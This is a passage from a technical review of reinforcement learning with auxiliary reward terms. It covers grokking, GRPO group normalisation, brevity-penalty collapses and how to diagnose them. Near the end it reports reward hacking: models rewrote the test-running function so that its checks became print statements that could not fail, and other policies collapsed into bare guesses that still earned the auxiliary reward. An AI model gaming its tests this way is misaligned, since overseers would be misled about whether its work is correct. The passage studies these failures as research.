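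That transformer and most of the runs by Power and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step outside the rescaling. Weight decay therefore doesn't speed up when the loss gradient shrinks, so these experiments resemble plain gradient ascent, in which only the auxiliary term's share of the update grows.

The evidence against the norm account begins with the original discovery of grokking, where Power and colleagues switched weight decay off for their million-step curve to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. However, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports no grokking in its one-layer transformers without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm rose throughout. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists two earlier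 results of the same kind, one on images of handwritten digits. If these results hold, a falling norm can't be necessary for grokking.

One explanation is that the usual classification loss isn't saturated when every training answer is right. It keeps falling as the network assigns higher probability to those answers, which the network can do just by scaling up its parameters. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that this scaling delays generalisation and eventually causes rounding errors that stop learning. On this view, weight decay helps mainly because it counteracts the scaling. The valley-floor theorem doesn't apply to this kind of loss, which has no minimum at any finite parameter values. Boursier and colleagues restrict their analysis to regression, where a model predicts quantities and can fit them exactly.

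They add that, as far as they know, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. An experiment in *Omnigrok* seems to contradict this. Liu and colleagues trained a network without weight decay on a regression task, predicting how easily an electric field distorts a molecule. When they tripled the starting parameters, test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. They attribute the drop to implicit regularisation. One possible source of that regularisation is the kind of noise that drives SGD along a valley floor.

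Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) test the norm's role most directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained a small network on modular addition without constraining its weight norm, and recorded the norm when the network grokked. This value varied by only 1–2% as they changed the amount of training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a similar but looser regularity, with a spread of about 15% across five networks. Truong and colleagues then held the norm at a chosen multiple of the value they had recorded for the rest of training, with 16 random seeds per setting.

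| Norm, relative to the critical value | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network could generalise at all of these norms, but each increase delayed generalisation considerably. No run at the highest norm had grokked by step 20,000, so an experiment that stopped there would have suggested that a large norm prevents grokking. Rescaling the parameters once, without holding the norm fixed afterwards, changed the timing of grokking by no more than about 15%, because training soon restored the norm.

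This result reconciles much of the evidence. In these networks the norm controls how fast they generalise, and weight decay speeds this up by lowering the norm, but a network whose norm can't fall still generalises eventually. The result may not carry over to language models, most of which rescale their internal signals at every layer. When Truong and colleagues added this rescaling to a small transformer, the overall size of most parameters no longer affected the output, and holding the norm of any one group of them high delayed grokking by at most a factor of two.

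The quantity that drifts need not be the ordinary norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced grokking with penalties that favour parameters equal to zero or matrices with simple structure. This is consistent with the general picture, in which the model first fits the data and then whichever secondary term still has a gradient shapes the solution. Late change isn't always an improvement, since *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites a report of networks that grokked and then, much later in training, lost the ability to generalise.

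A secondary term can also be strong enough to interfere before the main objective saturates. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 parameters learned addition modulo 10 under different amounts of weight decay. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay and in 90% with a decay of 0.1. With a decay of 1.0 it never grokked, and its best accuracy on unseen sums averaged 2%, well below the 10% expected from random guessing.

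## How group normalisation enlarges a small term when every answer is right

When every answer in a group is right, the standard deviation by which GRPO divides comes entirely from the auxiliary term, so tiny differences in brevity or style produce advantages as large as those that correctness normally produces. GRPO can therefore strengthen the auxiliary term's effect on the update. Under plain gradient ascent, that effect does not increase as performance nears its ceiling, and only its share of the update grows.

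### How the weight cancels

In full, the GRPO formula for a response's advantage is

advantage = (r − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where r is the response's reward, mean(r) and std(r) are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, set ε to 0.000001.

If every response is right, each has P = 1 and a reward of 1 + λA. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and λ then appears both above and below the line:

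advantage = λ(A − mean(A)) / (λ std(A) + ε) = (A − mean(A)) / (std(A) + ε/λ).

Unless λ std(A) is about as small as ε, the term ε/λ is negligible and the advantage doesn't depend on λ. If A has a standard deviation of 0.1, a designer would have to lower λ to 0.00001 for ε to halve the advantages.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem, four with 400 tokens and four with 600. A right answer earns 1 − λ × tokens/1000 and a wrong one earns 0. If all eight are right and λ is 0.001, the rewards are 0.9996 and 0.9994, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. If λ is 0.5, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The advantages are the same in both cases. The lower half of the table shows what happens when one of the longer answers is wrong.

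| Group | λ | Short right answers | Long right answers | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight right | 0.001 | +1 | −1 | none |
| All eight right | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | none |
| One long answer wrong | 0.001 | +0.3782 | +0.3776 | −2.65 |
| One long answer wrong | 0.5 | +0.54 | +0.15 | −2.60 |

The single wrong answer raises the standard deviation at λ = 0.001 from 0.0001 to 0.33. The gap between short and long right answers falls from 2 to about 0.0006, a factor of more than 3,000. In the mixed group the weight works roughly as its designer would expect, since raising λ from 0.001 to 0.5 widens the gap about 650 times. (These figures ignore ε and divide by the number of responses when computing the standard deviation. Gwak and Ritter divide by one less, which would turn ±1 into about ±0.94.)

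The advantage of the long right answers also changes sign. The update makes these answers more probable when the group contains one wrong answer, but less probable when every answer is right. In this example, a long right answer in the group with one wrong answer would have a negative advantage only if λ exceeded 0.71.

Capping the auxiliary term doesn't prevent this. In Gwak and Ritter's reward, a response scores 1 if it agrees with the group's most common answer and −1 if it doesn't, and the auxiliary term can add or subtract at most 0.05, so a response that disagrees can never outscore one that agrees. But when all eight responses agree, only the auxiliary term separates their rewards, and normalisation rescales these differences of a few hundredths of a point to a standard deviation of about 1. The same thing happens when all eight responses give the same wrong answer, because the main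 score depends only on agreement.

The scale of A cancels along with λ. If half of the eight right answers had 400 tokens and half had 401, a weight of 0.5 would still give them advantages of almost exactly +1 and −1. At a weight of 0.001, ε would start to matter and the advantages would shrink to about a third of that size.

A yes-or-no term behaves similarly. Suppose all eight answers are right, seven end with a summary, and the auxiliary term rewards summaries. The answer without one gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer would get if correctness were the only reward. Once every answer complies with a format term, normalisation has no differences to enlarge. This rarely happens with a length term, because answers rarely have exactly the same length.

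### How often every answer is right

If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all G answers in a group are right with probability p^G. The training method EFRame starts with groups of five, Gwak and Ritter use eight, and Lee and colleagues used sixteen in their brevity experiments.

| Success rate p | All right, G = 5 | All right, G = 8 | All right, G = 16 |
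|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 92% | 85% |

We can combine these frequencies with the advantages above to see how the pressure for brevity changes during training. Suppose λ is 0.001, groups have eight responses, and the right answers in each group split about evenly between 400 and 600 tokens. Averaged over all groups, the gap in advantage between short and long right answers is then about 0.008 at p = 0.5, 0.86 at p = 0.9 and 1.85 at p = 0.99. The pressure grows more than 200-fold with no change to the settings. Larger groups delay this growth, but they take more compute to sample and can't prevent it if p keeps rising.

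The same effect can occur when every answer in a group is wrong, if the auxiliary term also rewards wrong answers. Training then favours the shortest or tidiest of them. In the example above, however, all eight wrong answers would receive a reward of 0, so none would have an advantage. With eight responses per group, all-wrong groups make up 43% of groups at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01.

These shares are for prompts that all have the same success rate. A model that always solves 80% of the problems and solves the rest half the time also averages 90%, but about 80% of its groups of eight are entirely correct, rather than 43%. Any variation in success rate between prompts raises the share, because p^8 curves upwards.

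How much an advantage of ±1 changes the model also depends on the policy's gradients, the clipping that limits each GRPO update, and any KL penalty, as Gwak and Ritter point out. Short and long answers to an easy problem may also share most of their reasoning, in which case their opposite effects on the model would partly cancel.

### Earlier diagnoses of the effect

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) described this problem in an appendix to *EFRame*. They wrote that when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, terms for length, format or entropy (the randomness of the model's output) dominate the advantages, so training can reward a wrong answer for being short or penalise a right one for being long. They gave an example but didn't test the effect, and they mostly avoided it in their own training by rewarding only correctness.

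*APR* gives the derivation for groups where every answer is right. Its reward subtracts a penalty for each token that a model generates while rechecking an answer it has already reached. If the penalty coefficient has no effect in these groups, a designer can't use it to balance accuracy against length there, so the paper's main experiments train only on mixed groups.

The coefficient still affected results over whole runs. In a comparison under ordinary GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 250 steps with a penalty of either 0.0002 or 0.0005 per redundant token. The smaller penalty gave about 4% higher accuracy and about 4% less shortening. This is consistent with the algebra because the coefficient doesn't cancel in mixed groups, and the penalties were large enough to matter there too. Responses averaged about 1,400 redundant tokens at the start, so the penalties came to roughly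 0.28 and 0.70 points.

In another comparison in *APR*, the version trained only on mixed groups was as concise after 50 steps as ordinary GRPO was after 600. If groups with only right answers were the main source of pressure for brevity, leaving them out should have slowed the shortening. But that version also had a separate penalty for overlong responses, which *APR* credits for the speed, so the comparison can't isolate the contribution of the groups with only right answers.

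*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extended the diagnosis to groups that are almost uniform. They multiply the task reward by 1/(1 + αz), where z is a response's length relative to the group's average and α sets the strength of the length control. They note that if 15 of 16 responses are right, some of the longer right answers can have negative advantages. In the groups they sampled, the fraction of top-scoring responses with positive advantages fell as the share of right answers rose, even at α = 0.05.

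They also claim that the longest right answer must have a negative advantage however small α is, which is strictly true only if every answer is right. One wrong answer in sixteen, with its score of 0, lowers the group's mean by about a sixteenth. A right answer then falls below the mean only if its length lowers its score by more than that. At α = 0.33, the value they chose for mathematics, it would have to be about 27% longer than average. At α = 0.05 it would have to be 2.4 times the average length, and at α = 0.001 no answer in a group of sixteen could be long enough. So when the length control is weak, the effect fades quickly with the first wrong answer, as in the eight-answer example.

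Their paper also contains what may be the clearest sign of the effect in a real training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under GRPO for 800 steps with Arora and Zanette's brevity reward, which applies only to right answers. The two versions are labelled 0.01 and 0.2, apparently the weights on brevity.

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
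|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 87.2% | 5,788 | 41.0% | 12,885 |
| Brevity, 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,349 | 41.4% | 9,544 |
| Brevity, 0.2 | 60.5% | 1,265 | 41.3% | 10,412 |

On the easier benchmark, where groups with only right answers should be common, answers shrank by more than three quarters even at the smaller weight, and a weight 20 times as large shortened them only slightly more. On the harder benchmark, answers shrank much less and accuracy held steady. This is roughly what we would expect if normalisation cancelled the weight. However, accuracy on MATH-500 differed by 15 points between the two weights, so either the weight still had some effect or the runs varied by chance.

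Li, Lou and colleagues blame a different division. Arora and Zanette's reward already measures each answer's length in standard deviations from the group's average, so on easy prompts, where lengths hardly vary, a few extra tokens lower the reward a lot. The experiment can't separate the effect of this division from that of the one in GRPO. Arora and Zanette used the same kind of reward without dividing advantages by their standard deviation, and their model lost only one point of accuracy on MATH. That suggests GRPO's division caused some of the accuracy loss, but their model was also much larger.

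### The brevity runs that collapsed

Lee and colleagues tested whether a length penalty on wrong answers destabilises GRPO. They added the penalty to the reward with the fixed brevity bonus of 0.3, and did one run each with penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The table also includes their two runs with the fixed bonus but no penalty, which differ only in the random seed. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens per answer. The model started at 88.8% and 5,553 tokens.

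| Step | No penalty, first seed | No penalty, second seed | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
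| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty collapsed, and so did one of the two runs without one. Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers reliably causes collapse, while a bonus for right answers alone carries a smaller risk that depends on chance.

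The penalty could favour shorter wrong answers in two ways. In mixed groups, it makes longer wrong answers score slightly worse at every step, and the effect accumulates. In all-wrong groups, only the penalty makes the scores differ, so normalisation enlarges its effect. The second way is more plausible for a weight of 0.01. At that weight, two wrong answers 4,096 tokens apart in length differ by only 0.005 points, which in a mixed group becomes a difference in advantage of about 0.01. In an all-wrong group, normalisation cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 has as strong an effect as 0.10.

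Groups in which every answer is wrong are rare except on hard problems. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with sixteen responses per group, 2.8% of groups are all wrong at a success rate of 20%. At a success rate of 70%, only about 0.3% of groups are not a mix of right and wrong answers, and in nearly all of those every answer is right.

The five runs are weak evidence that the penalty matters. Two of them had no penalty, so if four of the five were going to collapse regardless of the penalty, there was a 40% chance that the survivor would be one of those two. The second seed without a penalty also followed almost the same path as the run with a penalty of 0.01, with similar lengths at steps 400, 600 and 800. Of the runs that collapsed, the one with the largest penalty took the longest to do so.

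### Two problems with the explanation

In a group of two responses, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two rewards, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the lengths differ by 1,000 tokens or by one. This contradicts the proof for groups of two wrong answers that Lee and colleagues give to support their account. They argue that the advantages grow without limit as the two lengths converge, because the standard deviation approaches zero, but the difference between the rewards shrinks at the same rate.

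Only the advantage per token of difference grows without limit. The gap of 2 between the advantages is 0.002 per token when the answers differ by 1,000 tokens and 2 per token when they differ by one. Advantages are also bounded in larger groups. In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is about 3.9 for a group of sixteen, and a single wrong answer among fifteen right ones already reaches that limit.

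Suppose each update slightly raises or lowers the probability of every sampled response in proportion to its advantage. If every answer in a group is right and the rewards differ only because of length, the average length falls in proportion to the standard deviation of the lengths, so the pull towards brevity weakens as lengths converge. A group split between 500 and 501 tokens would shorten by 1/200 as much as one split between 400 and 600. Normalising nearly identical answers is closer to adding noise, because it strongly reinforces some and discourages others over a trivial difference in length, and does the same to any other features that happen to distinguish them.

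The other problem is that the penalty, as printed, favours longer wrong answers. The reward for a wrong answer is −β(1 − ℓ/L), where β is the penalty's weight and ℓ/L is the fraction of the 8,192-token limit used, as in the brevity bonus. With β = 0.01, a wrong answer of 1,024 tokens scores −0.00875 and one of 4,096 tokens scores −0.005. The analysis instead assumes a reward of −βℓ, which favours the shorter answer. If the training code followed the printed formula, all-wrong groups pushed the model towards longer answers and can't explain why its answers got shorter.

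The results fit the printed formula slightly better. At steps 400 and 600, larger penalties went with longer answers, as expected if the term favours long wrong answers. But these are single runs, and the difference between the two seeds without a penalty was larger than the differences between penalties. A misprint in the formula is just as plausible.

Some other rewards in the same study also raise doubts about the role of wrong answers. A version that subtracts 0.3ℓ/L from every response's reward penalises long wrong answers, and it ended at 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. But accuracy fell further with two existing methods that Lee and colleagues tested for comparison, GRPO-LEAD and ReCut. The printed reward for GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and accuracy fell to 55.8%. ReCut gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, which favours longer ones, and accuracy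 fell to 65.6%.

All the collapsed runs used a reward that rises smoothly as right answers get shorter. Group normalisation scales such a term to full strength when every answer in a group is right, whatever the term's weight. Suppose the right answers to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, and the bonus is fixed at 0.3. When 70% of the answers in a group are right, differences in length spread the right answers' advantages by about 0.07. When all are right, the spread is 1, about 14 times as large. If this explains the collapses, the penalty on wrong answers may have contributed little, and the seed that collapsed without it is the typical case.

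This account could also explain why the collapsed runs didn't recover. If a model with very short reasoning always solves the easy problems and always fails the hard ones, most groups stay uniform instead of becoming mixed again as accuracy falls. The hard problems then provide no signal about correctness, while the easy ones keep rewarding brevity.

Lee and colleagues report a measurement that might help to test this. In stable runs, the share of groups with no variation in reward stayed below 35%, while in collapsing runs it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. If the figure refers to correctness alone, uniform groups became common shortly before the reward for brevity began to dominate, as we would expect if this account is right. If it refers to the whole reward, those groups had advantages of zero and so did not change the model. It is also hard to see how so many groups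 could lack variation when the reward depended on length.

The adaptive version, which cut the weight on brevity whenever accuracy fell, is harder to explain. It stayed stable for all 1,200 steps, even though changing the weight should make almost no difference in groups where every answer is right. The changes in weight may have worked through the mixed groups, or the stability may have come from measuring each answer against a token budget that moved with the recent average length of right answers. It could also have been luck, since Lee and colleagues report only one run of the adaptive version, and the fixed bonus also stayed stable with one of its two seeds.

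## Telling saturation apart from an easier term and from scarce success

When an auxiliary term rises while performance stays flat or falls, saturation is only one possible cause. The auxiliary reward may have been easier to get from the first step, or correct answers may be so rare that the auxiliary term is the only steady source of reward. Testing a more capable model helps tell these causes apart. As the model gets better at the task, the auxiliary term should gain influence if saturation is the cause, and lose influence if the auxiliary reward is merely easier or success is scarce.

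### A model of an easier term

Li and colleagues analyse the easier term in a simplified setting with one prompt, two yes-or-no rewards and three actions. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

| Action | Both rewards | P only | A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Task | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

If A rewards brevity, the auxiliary action could be a bare guess, which is always short and is correct with probability η. The task action is an honest attempt, and ρ measures how reliably it succeeds when it doesn't earn both rewards.

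If the reward is P + A, the auxiliary action earns 1 + η on average and the task action earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The auxiliary action therefore leads by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ).

With η = 0.1, the lead is 0.63 when ρ is 0.3, 0.09 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.009 when ρ is 0.99.

Their Theorem 1 shows that, as a result, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually drives the probability of the auxiliary action to 1, even from a policy that strongly favours the task. The theorem applies to any way of combining the two rewards that treats them alike, never lowers the combined reward when either one increases, and gives more for one reward than for none.

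The proof compares the two actions under the same random outcomes. If both would earn both rewards, they tie. If the honest attempt earns only P, the auxiliary action earns only A, and they also tie. If the honest attempt fails, the auxiliary action earns more. A response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, whatever the rest of the group earns, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage throughout training. The theorem ignores sampling noise and does not limit how long the switch can take. In one calculation with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, it took a million updates.

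Because the lead is proportional to 1 − ρ, the auxiliary term weakens in this model as the policy masters the task, which is the opposite of what saturation predicts. At ρ = 1 the two actions tie, and the policy settles on whichever was more probable at the start. But the model can't rule out saturation, because it contains no action that performs the task equally well and earns A more often. Correct answers can't gradually get shorter, for example, so A can grow only if the policy stops doing the task.

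With a weight of λ on A, the lead becomes (1 − η)(λ − ρ), so plain policy-gradient training leads the policy to choose the task whenever honest attempts succeed at a rate above λ. Under GRPO, the limit also depends on the starting policy. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight for groups of eight with η = 0.

| ρ | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, starting mostly on the task | GRPO, starting mostly on the auxiliary action |
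|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | none found |

In the last cell, the auxiliary action won at every weight down to 0.001. When no attempt in a group succeeds, the only rewards are 0 and λ, and normalisation cancels λ just as it does when every answer is right. The largest workable weight is therefore higher under GRPO than under plain policy gradient on easy prompts, and much lower on hard prompts.

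### Collapses far below the ceiling

Li and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. One auxiliary reward was given for answers under 200 tokens and another for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer. The table gives accuracy after 500 training steps. The constrained reward raises the weight on A when fewer than half of the responses earn A and lowers it when more than half do. The method in the last row normalises each term separately within the group before adding them.

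| Reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.8% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Correctness only | 31.0% | 31.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Equal weights | 11.9% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 15.5% | 2.7% | 20.0% | 49.2% |
| Constrained | 12.7% | 2.5% | 20.6% | 3.5% |
| Normalised separately | 13.7% | 2.4% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

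In every run that collapsed, more than 90% of the responses earned the auxiliary reward by the end, although accuracy still had plenty of room to rise. In the training curves, the auxiliary rate rises before accuracy falls. Short correct solutions to these problems exist, but most of the runs with a brevity reward ended in bare guesses of about nine tokens. Giving the auxiliary reward only for correct answers, which Li and colleagues call trust-anchored gating, avoided most of the drop in accuracy.

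The same thing happened with programs. When a bonus for running in under 60 milliseconds had the same weight as correctness, the 1.7B model solved 9.6% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 32.5% with correctness alone. The 4B model solved 35.0% and 59.3%, respectively. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the 1.7B model solved none and the 4B model solved 10.8%. Normalising the terms separately gave similar results.

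Scarce success can't explain all of this. Two Llama models started at 50% and 55% accuracy on an easier set of problems and reached 77% when rewarded only for correctness. Adding the reward for negative answers at equal weight left both below 7%.

The run that looks most like saturation used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and the reward for negative answers. Its accuracy stayed within about 2% of the correctness-only run's for most of training, then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. But accuracy can also fall late when the auxiliary term is simply easier. The two-reward model behaves this way when ρ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and it starts at 45% on the task action and 5% on the auxiliary one. It first moves towards the task, then switches, and the auxiliary action reaches 99% after about 10,000 updates.

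The declared reward also favoured negative answers from the start. A policy that always gives a negative answer earns at least 1 point per problem under P + A. An honest solver, whose answers are negative about 5% of the time, would need more than 95% accuracy to match it.

### An easy term that did no harm

An easier term doesn't always take over. In a small experiment with one random seed, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained for 100 steps on 100 GSM8K problems. It was rewarded for correct answers, for placing the answer inside tags, or for both, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The accuracy reward was given if the right number appeared anywhere in the response, while the accuracy in the table counts only the last number.

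| Reward | Accuracy, start to end | Correct format, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 22.8% to 2.5% | 43.8% to 100% |
| Accuracy only | 25.8% to 33.5% | 39.0% to 6.2% |
| Both | 25.8% to 32.5% | 39.0% to 83.8% |

The format was much easier to learn than the mathematics. When format was the only reward, compliance reached 97% within 20 steps and accuracy collapsed. Under the combined reward, accuracy ended only one point below the accuracy-only run, while compliance more than doubled.

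One response can easily earn both rewards, so the two-reward model is wrong to predict trouble early in the combined run. It predicts trouble because the format weight is 0.43 relative to accuracy, and only about 38% of responses earned the accuracy reward at the start and again after 40 steps. By the end, the policy trained on both terms averaged 0.57 under the combined reward, while the accuracy-only policy would have averaged about 0.37. The experiment shows an auxiliary term rising steeply while accuracy was still improving and far from its ceiling, but it was too short, and its 50 test problems too few, to show that the balance would last.

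### Whether a collapse raises the total reward

If the auxiliary term wins because it pays better, the collapsed policy should earn more under the declared reward than the correctness-only policy. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison, but it takes only simple arithmetic on their accuracies and auxiliary rates. For negative answers on the 1.7B model, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the correctness-only policy earns

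0.9 × 0.310 + 0.1 × 0.036 = 0.28,

and the collapsed policy earns

0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.12.

The same calculation for the other runs of that model gives a mixed picture.

| Auxiliary reward | Weights on P and A | Correctness-only policy | Collapsed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Negative answers | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Brevity | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
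| Negative answers | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

With equal weights, the collapse more than doubles the reward, so training followed the designers' formula. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed policies earn less than a policy the same model could have learned. These rates come from test problems and have noise of about 0.02, which could matter for the brevity run but is too small to explain a gap of 0.16.

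The model may have got stuck because its accuracy started low. At 6.8% accuracy, honest attempts earned a reward of about 0.06, while always answering with a negative number would have earned at least 0.10. Once accuracy reached 31%, honest attempts would have earned nearly three times as much as negative answers. The collapsed policy raised the reward from 0.06 to 0.12 but missed this larger gain.

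Group normalisation probably made this worse. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong and only one is negative. The negative answer gets an advantage of +2.65, whatever the weight on A. If one of the other seven had been right, the negative answer would have got about −0.08. Training with the 0.9 and 0.1 reward without dividing by the standard deviation would show how much of the collapse comes from this.

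The constrained reward gives further evidence that a policy can get stuck. Once more than half of the responses earned A, the weight on A fell to zero within about 20 steps, after which only correctness was rewarded. The 1.7B model still finished with 2.5% accuracy, and almost all its answers were negative. With so few correct answers, most groups would contain none, so the performance term would have no differences to reinforce in those groups.

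The 4B model didn't collapse into negative answers under the same weights, although it started with slightly lower accuracy. It may have learned to solve problems quickly enough for the correctness reward to overtake the other one, but one run isn't enough to establish that.

Success may have been scarce partly because the experiment limited answers to 512 tokens. Before training, both models averaged close to 500 tokens per answer, so many answers were probably cut off. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 5.0% on these problems with the 512-token limit and 67.8% with a limit of 8,192. A longer limit might have prevented some of the collapses without any change to the reward.

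### When correct answers are too rare to compete

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, directly changed the supply of correct answers. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The models were also allowed to rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it. This set-up has no separate auxiliary term, because rewriting that function corrupts P, but a hard way to earn reward still competes with an easy one.

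Both models went through three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds. In roughly the first 10 steps they often rewrote the tests, but their programs usually failed the new tests too. From about step 10 to step 25 they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

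Wu and Tang suspected that the return to hacking depended on how much reward honest solutions earned. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did go back. They then capped the number of correct programs that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase before hacking returned.

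If saturation had caused the switch to hacking, with little left to gain from honest solving, easier problems should have brought the switch forward, and cutting the reward for solving should not have reproduced it so closely at every level of the cap. The cap also slows the learning of honest solutions, so it can't distinguish the immediate effect of less reward from the later effect of less skill, but both are forms of scarce success. The timing must also depend on when a model discovers a hack that works, since early attempts at hacking failed even though correct solutions were just as rare then.

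In the two-reward model, scarce success and an easier term differ only in degree. The auxiliary action has the higher expected reward whenever its weight λ exceeds ρ, the success rate of honest attempts. At a weight of 1, this holds for every prompt on which honest attempts sometimes fail, but at 0.05 it holds only where they succeed less than 5% of the time.

### Two agents with more than one possible cause

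Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent inspects footage and uses editing tools over many turns before delivering a result. An outcome reward scored the result, and a process reward from a language model scored each turn. They normalised the two rewards separately and gave the process reward a weight of 0.5. After about 30 of the 50 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

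In another run they held the weight at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30.

| Training | Average task score | Runs cut off before finishing | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the agent kept collecting evidence and often used up its budget before delivering anything. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent came to overuse habits, such as visual inspection, that had helped at first. This is consistent with saturation if the gains from better editing had run out by update 30, but equally consistent with an easier term, since examining more footage is probably easier than finishing a good edit.

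Scarce success fits the evidence less well. The fixed process reward beat the outcome reward alone (0.239 against 0.201) on only one task type, which involves sound and transitions and had the lowest starting score. On choosing shots, where the untrained agent already scored 0.657, the fixed process reward lowered the score to 0.482. But the task types use different scoring rules, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that success was rare.

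The run with the reduced weight is good evidence that the process reward caused the decline, but it can't show why, because removing an auxiliary term should stop its growth under all three explanations. The outcome-only run after update 30 would be a more useful comparison. If it was still improving, performance had not saturated, and the process reward was diverting training from further gains.

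*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that is similarly hard to classify. Its reward combined a score for overlap with the right answer, a bonus for words found in the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, while the share of test questions with an exactly correct answer had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Training broke down around step 1,302, and again after Verma doubled the maximum length.

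Verma blames the easier terms, which gave reward whether or not the answer was right. The text describes an agent that searched a lot to look diligent, but the log summary shows about one search per question at step 1,000, which looks more like a response to the penalty on searching. Tests that removed one term at a time could have shown which term mattered. However, the run without the bonus for retrieved words ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without the search penalty stopped at about step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty never started.

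Elsewhere in the book, Verma reports that an agent trained on answer overlap alone collapsed, while one trained on several terms survived. Verma's explanation is that the other terms still provided a gradient after overlap had saturated. If so, the same mechanism may have caused the linear reward to fail. Accuracy of 27% is far from the ceiling, but the agent could have reached the limit of what it could learn from overlap, after which the other terms would dominate the updates. The available figures can't distinguish this from the other terms being easier from the beginning.

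### Tests that separate the causes

Most of these ambiguities come from comparing only the start and end of a run. The following tests would give different results depending on the cause.

| Test | If performance has saturated | If the auxiliary term is easier | If success is too rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort prompts by success rate | A rises most where success is near 100% | A rises across a wide range | A rises most where success is near zero |
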